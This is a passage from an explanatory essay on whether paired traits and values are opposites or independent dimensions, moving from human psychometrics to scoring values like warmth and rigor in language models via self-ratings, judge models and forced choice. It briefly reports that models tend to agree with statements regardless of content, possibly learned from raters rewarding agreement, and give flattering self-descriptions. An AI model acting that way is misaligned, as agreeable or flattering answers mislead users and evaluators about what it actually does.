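6. The sample must include enough cases at both ends of the supposed line. It should also include situations likely to produce both qualities at once, along with ordinary ones for comparison. Happy students on an ordinary afternoon can't reveal much about sadness, and a set of tax questions can't reveal much about warmth.

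7. Researchers should look at the full pattern of paired scores as well as the correlation. Perfect opposites produce an L, with no cases high on both except those due to error, and the ordinary situations give an estimate of how many such errors to expect.

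## Other human traits and values once measured as opposites

Researchers have also debated whether several other pairs are opposites or independent dimensions. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin list masculine–feminine and liberal–conservative among the dichotomies that both lay people and psychological theorists tend to think in. Researchers later gave each side of both pairs its own scale, and did the same for materialist and postmaterialist values and for satisfaction and dissatisfaction at work. In the first three pairs, the two sides proved at least partly independent. Job satisfaction and dissatisfaction also seemed independent until researchers corrected for careless answers and for respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they were given.

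### Masculinity and femininity

*Sex and Personality*, a 1936 book by Lewis Terman and Catharine Cox Miles, introduced a test of masculinity–femininity. They kept questions that men and women tended to answer differently. Typically male answers added a point and typically female answers subtracted one, so the total placed each person on a single scale from feminine to masculine. Later tests worked in much the same way.

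Anne Constantinople (1973), in *Masculinity-Femininity: An Exception to a Famous Dictum?*, reviewed these tests and concluded that their designers had assumed a single bipolar dimension without testing for one. The available evidence pointed to several. Part of the problem is that the designers chose questions that separated men from women, and such questions need not measure a single dimension. For example, men are on average taller than women and have shorter hair, so height minus hair length would separate the sexes quite well. But long hair isn't the opposite of height, and among men alone the two may be unrelated.

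In *The Measurement of Psychological Androgyny* (1974), Sandra Bem measured masculinity and femininity on separate scales. Student judges rated how desirable American society considers various traits in a man and in a woman. Bem kept twenty traits they rated more desirable in a man, including "assertive" and "analytical", and twenty they rated more desirable in a woman, including "tender" and "warm". Respondents then rated how well each trait described them, from 1 to 7. The two scores were only weakly correlated, at +0.11 for men and −0.14 for women at Stanford, and −0.02 for men and −0.07 for women at a junior college.

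Bem's first scoring method obscured this result. It classified people by the difference between their two scores and counted anyone with a small difference as androgynous. This put people high on both scales in the same group as people low on both, like models A and B in the first section. Janet Spence, Robert Helmreich and Joy Stapp objected in 1975. In their own data, people high on both had the highest self-esteem and people low on both had the lowest. Bem accepted the objection and switched to four groups.

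Later critics doubted that Bem's scales measure masculinity and femininity. The words "masculine" and "feminine" are among the forty traits, and in 1979 Elazar Pedhazur and Toby Tetenbaum reported that these two formed a separate factor, with opposite signs. Spence later described the other traits as measures of assertiveness and concern for others. If she was right, Bem showed that a person can be both assertive and tender, but "masculine" and "feminine" as self-descriptions were still nearly opposites. Readers had similarly misunderstood the label "Positive Affect."

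The near-zero correlations also come from raw scores. Most of the traits are flattering and none are reverse-keyed, so the correlations might be somewhat more negative without response bias.

### Liberalism and conservatism

Political scientists have long placed people on a single line from left to right. One of them, Howard Lavine, notes that nearly all research on public opinion likewise assumes that attitudes run from negative to positive. Defenders of the left-right line say it has worked well for two centuries and combines two related disagreements, one over social change and the other over inequality.

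From the 1950s the psychologist Fred Kerlinger argued that liberalism and conservatism are two separate sets of concerns. He reasoned that people can have political attitudes about so many things, such as private property, religion, racial equality and trade unions, that most people find it too complex to hold consistent views on all of them. They organise their attitudes around either the liberal set or the conservative set and have no consistent attitude toward the other. On his account, a conservative cares about religion and property and may be indifferent to unions, whereas we would expect hostility to unions if liberalism and conservatism were opposite ends of one scale.

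*The Structure of Social Attitudes in Three Countries* tested this with scales that asked for reactions to such concepts. If liberalism and conservatism were opposite ends of one line, liberal and conservative items should appear on the same factors with opposite signs. Instead, each factor generally contained only liberal or only conservative items, and negative loadings were mostly small. A second factor analysis, which looked for broader dimensions behind the first factors, produced two main ones, liberalism and conservatism, that were uncorrelated.

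This evidence for separate scales is weaker than it seems. Here too, a habit of responding favourably could hide a negative correlation. Some kinds of factor analysis also force the factors to be uncorrelated, so their independence is an assumption of the method.

Later researchers divided political attitudes by subject, usually into economic attitudes (taxes, welfare) and cultural ones (abortion, immigration). A single left–right line works only if people who are right-wing on one are usually right-wing on the other. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, examined surveys from 99 nations and found this pattern uncommon. Right-wing cultural and economic attitudes more often correlated negatively, because many people wanted protection in both areas and others wanted freedom in both. Two dimensions may not fit everywhere either. Delespaul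 (2025), in *A Common Two-Dimensional Structure*, questions whether the attitudes of voters in eight European democracies share one economic–cultural structure.

The distinction between economic and social views also matters for AI models. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes from "AI models' values are very different from most people's", a June 2026 analysis in The Economist. Its journalists gave models the questions from a regular poll of American voters and scored the two kinds of views separately. Most models leaned left. Grok models were closer to the centre on economics but as liberal as the rest on social issues, while DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model. A single left–right score could hide this difference by giving Grok and DeepSeek similar positions.

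### Materialist and postmaterialist values

According to Ronald Inglehart's theory of postmaterialism, people who grow up amid scarcity put economic and physical security first, while people who grow up secure put more weight on self-expression and political participation. Inglehart (2007) describes this change between generations as a shift in what people give "top priority".

Hino and Imai (2008) recount in *Ranking vs. Rating* that 1973 surveys in the European Community used Inglehart's questionnaire, which asked people to rank twelve national goals. Six were materialist, such as fighting rising prices, and six were postmaterialist, such as protecting free speech. Inglehart's factor analysis found one dimension with the two groups at opposite ends. But people cannot rank every goal first, and this alone makes the ranks correlate negatively, averaging about −0.09 with twelve goals. Inglehart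 considered this effect minor.

Clive Bean and Elim Papadakis asked Australians to rate the goals before ranking them. The opposition between materialist and postmaterialist goals did not appear in the ratings. All twelve goals were correlated with the main dimension in the same direction, so people who cared more about free speech also tended to care more about prices. When they looked for two dimensions, they found a materialist one and a postmaterialist one, which were uncorrelated.

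Inglehart (1994), in *Polarized Priorities or Flexible Alternatives*, a comment on Bean and Papadakis's article, agreed with most of their analysis but disputed their interpretation. Hino and Imai report three main arguments by Inglehart. The first is that rating scales inflate positive correlations, because many respondents hurry down the list and give everything a high mark. The second is that the two dimensions were uncorrelated because Bean and Papadakis had used varimax rotation, which forces that result. The third is that a survey should make people choose, because values are about priorities.

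His complaint about hurried respondents has some support. In the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States, about 10% of respondents gave the same rating to all thirteen items in a list. When Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin removed these respondents, the rating results moved closer to the ranking results. But this remedy also discards people who thought carefully and valued everything equally.

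Hino and Imai tried to correct both formats. After Japan's 2007 upper-house election, they randomly assigned respondents either to rank the twelve goals or to rate them on an eleven-point scale, so that answers in one format couldn't influence answers in the other. They analysed 522 rankings and 811 sets of ratings.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | one dimension, mostly with the two groups at opposite ends | two dimensions, correlated at +0.42 |
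| Ratings | one dimension, with all twelve goals pointing the same way | two dimensions, correlated at +0.79 |

The correction for the ratings was an extra factor that raised or lowered all twelve goals equally, to account for the habit of giving high marks. The analysis of the rankings used a model that estimates the ratings behind the ranks. I would be cautious about the figure from the rankings, because a ranking doesn't change if someone cares more about every goal, so the model's estimate of that overall level depends on its assumptions. Under Inglehart's own scoring of the ranks, the correlation fell to about +0.26.

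 The first figure is sturdier, though it too depends on the habit affecting every goal equally.

Hino and Imai go a little too far in concluding that Inglehart's single dimension is an artifact. A ranking records only how a person's goals stand relative to one another, so it would set materialist and postmaterialist goals against each other whether the underlying ratings correlated at +0.8 or −0.8. Their data therefore count against the idea that people who want one group of goals don't want the other, but leave open whether people differ in which group they put first. By the formula in the first section, if the two scores had equal variance, the difference between them would account for about 29% of the total variation at a correlation of +0.42 and 10% at +0.79. Inglehart can answer that this difference is what matters in politics, because almost everyone wants both stable prices and free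 speech, but governments sometimes have to choose between them.

The rankings themselves pose a harder problem for Inglehart. The twelve goals form three sets of four, and if the rankings capture people's priorities, someone who puts postmaterialist goals first in one set should tend to do so in the others. The ranking format doesn't force the sets to disagree. Yet *Postmaterialism in world societies*, which covers 42 societies surveyed in 1990–93, reports that the correlations between the three sets were "nearly random" and that in three-quarters of the countries the indexes failed minimum criteria for a dimension. *Postmaterialism as a Dimension of Cultural Change* recounts Scott Flanagan's long-standing objection that the index mixes dimensions that researchers ought to keep separate.

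Measurements of AI models have nonetheless used the index as one of the inputs to the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. According to the GitHub project *ai values*, ten survey questions contribute to the two axes. The Economist put 25 leading models on this map. As Why Evolution Is True describes the chart, most were more secular and closer to the self-expression end than the Western democracies they resembled, while Grok combined high self-expression with unusually traditional values. The map can show that combination because it has two axes, but each axis is a bipolar scale, so the map can't distinguish a model that values both security and self-expression from one that values neither.

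### Satisfaction and dissatisfaction at work

Frederick Herzberg challenged the view that job satisfaction and dissatisfaction are opposite ends of one scale. In a study published in 1959, he asked hundreds of professionals what made them satisfied with their jobs and what made them dissatisfied. According to EBSCO, the two sets of answers differed greatly. In *One More Time*, Herzberg concluded that the opposite of job satisfaction is "no job satisfaction", and that the opposite of dissatisfaction is no dissatisfaction. In his account, satisfaction came from the work itself, while conditions such as pay and company policy could make people unhappy, but improving them would only bring people to neutral.

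Managers embraced the theory, but psychologists argued over it for a decade. Victor Vroom and others objected that Herzberg relied on a single method, asking people what caused their satisfaction and dissatisfaction. People may credit themselves when work goes well and blame the company when it goes badly, which would produce two different lists of causes even if satisfaction and dissatisfaction were exact opposites. *Factors Which Affect Satisfaction and Dissatisfaction of Teachers* found some of the factors that Herzberg predicted would affect only one or the other, but it also relied on what people reported as causes.

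Questionnaires seemed to offer better evidence. Satisfaction and dissatisfaction items tended to form separate factors. In four samples, each score helped predict how much employees did beyond their formal duties, even when researchers controlled for the other score.

Kam and Meyer (2015), in *How careless responding and acquiescence response bias can influence construct dimensionality*, tested whether response habits could explain the split. A few careless people can do a surprising amount of damage. Suppose 100 employees rate their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5:

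| | "I am satisfied" | "I am dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| 45 careful employees | 4 | 2 |
| 45 careful employees | 2 | 4 |
| 10 employees who agree with everything | 5 | 5 |

Among the 90 careful employees, the correlation is −1. Including the other ten weakens it to −0.43, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of two dimensions.

Kam and Meyer surveyed 666 employees from different organisations and measured both careless responding and acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Each weakened the negative correlation between satisfaction and dissatisfaction. When they controlled for both, the correlation was not significantly different from −1. Satisfaction and dissatisfaction then also had similar relations to other measures, so the apparent difference in their consequences largely disappeared.

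A result that isn't significantly different from −1 doesn't rule out a small distinction. In *The Role of Valence in Construct Dimensionality Debates*, Kam found that bias also came from how favourable an item sounds, which accounted for close to 10% of the variance in responses. Careless responding amplified this effect but didn't fully explain it. In *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited*, Santalla-Banderali and Alvarado (2022) saw a similar change in a measure of work performance. Among 500 workers, mostly in Ecuador, a single dimension fitted poorly until they controlled for acquiescence.

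### Different causes and different consequences

Herzberg was right that different causes would be good evidence for two dimensions. His interviews couldn't establish causes, but experiments and treatment trials can. Stephens and colleagues cite a trial of a psychological therapy in which two-thirds to three-quarters of the participants who improved did so on distress or wellbeing but not both. Some of them may have improved on both but narrowly missed the threshold on one, so the size of the group matters less than whether some treatments reliably change one measure without changing the other.

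Inglehart's theory traces both of his value types to how secure people were in childhood, which is a reason to expect them to be opposite ends of a single line. But security might make people care more about free speech without making them care less about prices. Similarly, Hino and Imai point out that in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which Inglehart drew on, people who have moved on to higher needs still depend on the basic ones. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with rankings, because moving one goal up necessarily moves another down.

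Consequences allow a more exact test. If dissatisfaction d is simply satisfaction s with the sign reversed, then for any third variable z

corr(d, z) = −corr(s, z)

If satisfaction and dissatisfaction are exact opposites and satisfaction correlates with staying in a job at +0.3, dissatisfaction must correlate with it at −0.3, apart from measurement error. Bem's masculinity and femininity scales don't show this pattern. In a 1983 meta-analysis, Bernard Whitley found that masculinity scores predicted self-esteem much better than femininity scores did. Some of the difference may come from overlap between the masculinity and self-esteem measures, because describing oneself as self-reliant is close to reporting high self-esteem.

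Two scales can clearly differ in what they predict even when they measure two halves of a single dimension, with each scale stopping at zero. Suppose miserable employees quit, while neutral and delighted ones stay at the same rate. A dissatisfaction scale will then predict quitting better than a satisfaction scale, although everyone is on one line from miserable to delighted. Plotting the quitting rate along the whole line would show it falling until neutral and then levelling off. Kam adds that favourable items tend to correlate with each other whatever they measure, and recommends checking against objective behaviour instead of more self-reports.

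The pair that remained opposites after correction was also the only pair of true antonyms, like happiness and sadness. "Assertive" and "tender" are not antonyms, and neither are free speech and stable prices. Stephens and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Wellbeing fell steadily as depression, its nearest opposite among their measures, became more severe, but anxiety and stress did not meet their criteria for a bipolar relation with wellbeing.

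## Scoring each value separately in language models

Scoring warmth and rigor separately distinguishes a model that expresses both values from one that expresses neither, which a single scale running from warmth to rigor can't do. Researchers can ask a model to rate itself on each value or have a second model, known as a judge, rate its replies. But anything that raises or lowers both scores together changes how the two values seem to be related, and in language models this effect can be large enough to make exact opposites appear positively correlated.

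### Testing models with opposite statements

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. Each trait has a roughly even mix of the two. The models answered each item in a fresh conversation, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

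The forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items work like separate scales for a pair of opposites. If the scales measure what they are meant to, respondents who score high on one should score low on the other.

Meyer and colleagues assume that two things shape an answer besides random error. One is the trait, and the other is response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item is about. In symbols,

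answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the respondent's bias and e is random error. The key k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. A strong trait therefore raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a positive bias raises both.

Random error mostly averages out over many items, which leaves

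forward average = θ + b

reverse average = 2m − θ + b

The constant 2m doesn't affect how the averages vary between respondents, so their covariance is

cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = var(b) − var(θ)

This is the algebra that made excitement and nervousness look independent, with response bias in place of activation. The covariance is negative if respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positive if they differ more in bias. When trait and bias are unrelated to each other, the correlation is

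r = (var(b) − var(θ)) / (var(b) + var(θ))

The correlation equals −1 if there is no bias and 0 if the bias and the trait vary equally, so bias can hide an opposition. For example, suppose warmth and coldness are perfect opposites, and four models rate themselves from 1 to 5 on each.

| | True warmth (midpoint 3) | Bias | "I am warm" | "I am cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 4 | +1 | 5 | 3 |
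| Model E | 4 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Model F | 2 | +1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model G | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns have a correlation of exactly 0, so a researcher who saw only these ratings would conclude that warmth and coldness are independent. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the bias would be the same each time.

### What the 56 models did

In the real data, bias varied more than the traits did. These are the correlations between the forward and reverse averages:

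| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

People who say they worry a lot tend to deny that they keep their cool. But the models that agreed more with statements about worrying also agreed more with statements about keeping cool.

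Rearranging the formula for r gives the share of variation that comes from bias as (1 + r) / 2. For extraversion, bias accounts for about 90% of the variation between models and 12% of the variation between people. Across the five traits, the share is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

Several simple explanations do not account for this pattern. The correlations still range from +0.55 to +0.74 without the five models that gave the same number in answer to every item. Language models often mishandle negation, and many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", but using only reverse-keyed items without negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08. The bias is not limited to small models either. Among the 46 models with downloadable weights, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant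 for any trait.

The share could be this high (81–90%) because models differ greatly in bias or because they differ little in the trait. Both seem to be true here, since the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint while their biases spread in both directions. These self-ratings are therefore a poor way to rank models against each other, though a given model's answers may still carry information.

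A harder objection is that the response model treats agreement with both statements as bias by definition. The graduates who told Larsen and colleagues that they felt both happy and sad would count as yes-sayers. The second half of the study makes it unlikely that any of the language models really are a mixture of both sides of a trait. In it, Meyer and colleagues gave the models 24 measures of risk preference, some of which involve choices between options labelled A and B. A model that prefers option B both when B is the risky choice and when it is the safe one is responding to the label or the position, not showing mixed feelings about risk.

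### High reliability without a trait

The risk measures also vary in the share of their items that are reverse-keyed, from none to half. This let Meyer and colleagues examine reliability, which psychologists often judge by whether answers to different items rise and fall together. A common index is Cronbach's alpha, with values above about 0.7 usually considered acceptable.

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the items barely correlated after the usual recoding, and alpha fell as low as −0.52. Across all 29 instruments (the five personality traits and the 24 risk measures), the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). The pattern held across ten ways of presenting the questions, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95.

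A researcher who writes ten statements such as "I care about the user's feelings" and finds that models answer them consistently hasn't yet shown that the scale measures warmth. If rigor has a similar scale, the two will also share the bias. With equal variances, the observed correlation between the two scales is

observed r = p + (1 − p) × true r

where p is the share of variation that comes from bias. Suppose warmth and rigor really correlate at −0.6. With p at 0.12, roughly the human level for the personality traits, the observed correlation is −0.41. With p at 0.85, it is +0.76, and a fairly strong opposition looks like a strong alliance.

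That calculation uses estimates of p from personality measures, and Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk preference, not values such as warmth and rigor. Some of their items, such as "I like to go to parties", also suit people better than models, and bias might be smaller on questions that make sense for a language model. But bias was larger on average for the risk measures than for personality. Meyer and colleagues suggest this may be because training data contain more material about personality tests.

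Only ten of the models were proprietary. These came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, and included some of the most capable in the study. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, but less strongly, and their average bias across the instruments was about half that of the downloadable models. Ten is too few for firm conclusions about how companies' models differ, but the trend is encouraging. Each model also counted as a single respondent in its default state, so the study can't show whether one model's warmth and rigor conflict across its conversations.

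### The direction of the bias

Researchers have warned about this problem since the early personality tests on chatbots. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Their measure of "agree bias", which is twice b in the response model above, averaged near zero among about a million people who took the test online. On a five-point scale, it was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's score was within the human range but higher than 89% of people's.

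Sühr and colleagues also had the models answer a second questionnaire while playing different characters. The answers appeared reliable, with alphas above 0.9 for GPT-4 in one setting, but the statistical model behind the questionnaire fitted them poorly. They suggested that models learn to agree because human raters reward agreement during training. This may explain the results for those three models, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions.

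Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion about the direction of the bias. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. A neutral version might ask whether a clause is valid or void, while others ask "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English the models lean toward answering "no", whether that expresses agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

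Braun's counts give reason to doubt that conclusion. The "agree" and "disagree" versions act as forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Someone with a consistent view of a clause will answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, whether they think the clause is valid or void, so "no" should make up exactly half of the answers across the two versions. It made up 51% of GPT-4o's answers but only 35–40% of the other four models' answers, which indicates a lean toward "yes". Braun compared how often models answered "no" to the "disagree" question with how often they chose the second option in the neutral version, although that "no" corresponds to the first option. The study shows that wording changes models' answers considerably, but it doesn't establish a general lean toward "no".

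Other evidence suggests that this bias has no general direction across models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased toward "yes" and others strongly biased toward "no". A bias shared by every model would shift all their scores equally and would not change the correlations. Because the bias differs between models, each model needs its own correction.

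### Differences that survive correction

Models still differ after correcting for bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten downloadable models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as concreteness and morality. They separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its word-specific patterns. Those patterns accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, and a model's patterns on one quality helped predict its patterns on the others.

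The smallest figure was 4.8%, for how positive or negative a word is. To measure this, Kriegmair and Wulff had models rate positivity and negativity on separate scales from 0 to 3, then subtracted one from the other to match existing human data. As a result, a word like "bittersweet" can get the same score of 0 as "table".

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, measured values through self-ratings. Forty-four models read realistic replies to people's questions and rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. The researchers had chosen replies that people who held a given value strongly tended to rate as similar to their own thoughts. They reversed the order of the answer options in half of the prompts, which should cancel any tendency to pick the first or last option. They also subtracted each model's average rating across all items.

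In the corrected scores, models tended to rank benevolence, security and self-direction above tradition, power and achievement. Like the correction in the first section, this one removes a model's overall level and any bias shared by every item, so the scores show only relative priorities.

### Letting a judge score the replies

A judge model avoids the oddness of asking a model about itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used one to score replies on pairs of values. (This is a different team from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, whose study of value conflicts came up in the first section.)

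The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that set the two values against each other. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. The researchers also generated two more versions of each request, each leaning heavily toward one of the values. After removing failures, they had more than 410,000 requests and judged about 300,000 of them distinct enough.

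The responses came from twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. On the pricing question, Claude Opus 4's responses strongly favored equity, while GPT-4.1's emphasized profitability.

Scoring took two steps, because directly asking a model for a number tends to give inconsistent results. First, Claude 4 Opus wrote a rubric for each value, with seven sample answers to the request ranging from extreme opposition to the value (0) through neutrality (3) to extreme support (6). Then, for each value, a judge matched each of the twelve real replies to the sample answer it most resembled.

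Each rubric had to vary one value while holding the other fixed. This rule is essential for separate scales, because otherwise the answer most opposed to equity would probably be the one most concerned with profit, and the two rubrics would be the same scale reversed. Under the rule, a reply that finds a profitable way to charge poor communities less could score 6 on both.

The scales have a weakness at the low end, because 0 means opposing a value rather than not expressing it. A reply that never mentions equity could score 3, and so could one that weighs the arguments for and against it. Each scale is therefore bipolar, running from opposition to support. This suits the purpose of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, who wanted to know which side models take.

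The researchers measured disagreement between models by the standard deviation, or spread, of their scores. They calculated it for each of the two values and kept the larger result. If six models score 3 and six score 6, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

There is some evidence that these scores reflect meaningful differences. When OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly, all five replies broke or arguably broke OpenAI's published specification for model behavior 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when they disagreed little. But language models judged both the values and the violations, so the two results aren't fully independent.

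The disagreement measure covers one value at a time, so it doesn't show whether models that score higher on equity score lower on business. A researcher would have to correlate the two scores across replies to find out. The existing data would allow this, but the choice of requests and the judging method would both affect the result.

### Requests that force a choice

Suppose that out of 100 requests, 10 force a choice between warmth and rigor and 90 allow both. On the 10 that force a choice, half of the replies score 6 for warmth and 1 for rigor, and the other half score the reverse. On the other 90, half of the replies are careful and score 6 on both, and half are lazy and score 1 on both. The correlation between warmth and rigor is +0.8 across all 100 requests, but −1 across the 10 that force a choice.

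A study that uses only difficult requests would find the two values perfectly opposed, and that finding would be correct for those requests. But the study couldn't show how often the values occur together in ordinary use, because it leaves out the requests where they can.

The requests that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated are even more selective. Two of the three versions of each request lean heavily toward one value, so a model that goes along with the user will often favour that value at the expense of the other. Random pairing also gives values that rarely arise together in practice the same weight as values that often do. These choices suit the study's aim of finding gaps in a specification, but they would exaggerate the conflict between values if used to measure how values combine.

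Ordinary conversations can mislead in the opposite direction. If nearly every request is easy, a model may look both warm and rigorous until a request puts the two in conflict.

### How a judge can link two scores

Even with a perfect sample of requests, an assumption about how the values relate may skew the judge's scores. The scoring prompt that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used states that the request involves a trade-off between the two values, and the judge scores all twelve replies on both values in a single response. This could make the judge less likely to give a reply 6 for business effectiveness after giving it 6 for equity. The instruction to hold one value fixed applied to the rubrics, not to the scoring. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues acknowledge that relying mainly on Claude models as judges may introduce bias.

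Most research on judges has found the opposite bias, the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments found that correctness, completeness and style all loaded at about 0.8 on the same factor, while conciseness was mostly separate. This could be a halo effect, but replies that are more correct may also really be more complete and better written.

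Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate these explanations. Twelve judge models scored 977 Portuguese student essays on five skills. A statistical model then predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the skill's difficulty. The differences between the actual and predicted scores correlated between skills at 0.26 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. When six of the cheaper judges scored each skill in a separate request, the typical correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli found no good evidence that the judges have a stronger halo effect than trained human raters.

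When a judge scores several qualities at once, its earlier scores may also influence later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had judges score summaries on four qualities in one response and moved coherence to different places in the order. The coherence scores changed with its position, which suggests this kind of anchoring. Anchoring could make scores for warmth and rigor more similar or more different, depending on how the judge relates the two qualities.

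The halo effect makes two values look more compatible, and an expected trade-off makes them look more opposed. A study with both problems could be wrong in either direction, or the two errors could cancel out. Researchers could at least measure the second effect by having the same judge score the same replies with and without the mention of a trade-off.

Judges also differ in severity. In Sunkavalli's study, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. A constant shift leaves correlations unchanged, so this doesn't matter much for them when a single judge scores every reply. But it matters a great deal when different judges score different models, because the models with a lenient judge would score higher on both warmth and rigor, just as if they had a positive response bias.

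### Making separate scales trustworthy

For self-ratings, the most important feature is an equal number of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for each value. A warmth scale should include coldness, and a rigor scale should include sloppiness. The estimate is then

value = m + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

For models D and E in the example above, this gives 3 + (5 − 3) / 2 = 4 and 3 + (3 − 1) / 2 = 4. With the bias removed, the two models get the same score, matching their equal true warmth. The method puts warmth and coldness on a single scale, which is reasonable because they are antonyms, but it lets warmth vary independently of rigor.

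Good opposites are hard to write for some values. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items instead, so that a high number sometimes means "disagree". They have not tested this, but reversing the scale on every item did not solve the problem.

Balancing the items doesn't stop a model from giving flattering answers. Most models will probably describe themselves as warm rather than cold and rigorous rather than sloppy, and a model that does so will score high on both warmth and rigour. Two possible remedies are to have the model compare equally attractive statements or to score what it does instead of how it describes itself.

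When a judge scores the values, each request should cover only one value and not mention the other or a trade-off. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments as its main method. The rubric should start at "not present" and describe what each level looks like. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) that changing only the rating scale could shift a measured bias by up to 0.93 points, though they considered judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate.

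Researchers can also test directly whether a judge keeps two values apart. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of changes to texts, each meant to affect a particular quality, and found that judges often confused one quality with another. The same approach would work for values. Adding a sentence of encouragement to a reply without changing its analysis should raise the warmth score but not the rigor score. Removing a step from the analysis should lower only the rigor score. If both scores change each time, some of the correlation between them comes from the judge.

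The same version of the same judge should score every model. Sunkavalli found that upgrading a judge could shift its average score by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and that rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of five such shifts. Repeating a request and averaging the results made scores more stable but not more accurate. Reliability also needs checking for each value, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agree much better on some criteria than on others. If warmth scores are reliable but rigor scores are noisy, the measured correlation between them will be weak even if the two values are strongly related.

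Finally, the test should include both ordinary requests and requests designed to make the values conflict, with results reported separately. The ordinary requests show how often a model is both warm and rigorous, and the conflicting ones show which it gives up when it can't be both.

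## What forced choice between values can and cannot show

A forced choice stops a model from rating itself highly on both warmth and rigor, because it has to choose between them. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, give two further reasons why evaluators of language models like the format. It doesn't require different models to use a rating scale in the same way, and showing each pair in both orders cancels any tendency to pick the first option.

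Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing*, list three versions of the format used in personality tests: picking the statement that fits best, ranking every statement in a block, and naming the best and worst fit. All three record how a respondent prioritizes values, but none directly records how much of each value the respondent has. Measuring that requires extra assumptions or extra options.

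### Counting the choices

The simplest scoring method gives a value one point each time the model picks it. Suppose evaluators ask three models, A and B from the first section and a new model H, to choose between warmth, rigor and efficiency, two at a time and ten times per pair. Each model always picks the value it expresses more strongly, and splits its choices evenly when it expresses both equally.

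| | True levels (warmth, rigor, efficiency) | Points (warmth, rigor, efficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6, 6, 3 | 15, 15, 0 |
| Model B | 1, 1, 3 | 5, 5, 20 |
| Model H | 4, 4, 1 | 15, 15, 0 |

Including efficiency again separates A from B, but A and H get identical scores, even though A expresses every value more strongly than H. Each model has 30 points to distribute, so none can score high or low on everything. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, call such scores ipsative and warn that they don't support valid comparisons between respondents.

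A fixed total also creates negative correlations. Let k scores each have variance v, and let c be the average covariance between them. Since the total never varies, its variance is zero:

kv + k(k − 1)c = 0

The average correlation is therefore

c / v = −1 / (k − 1)

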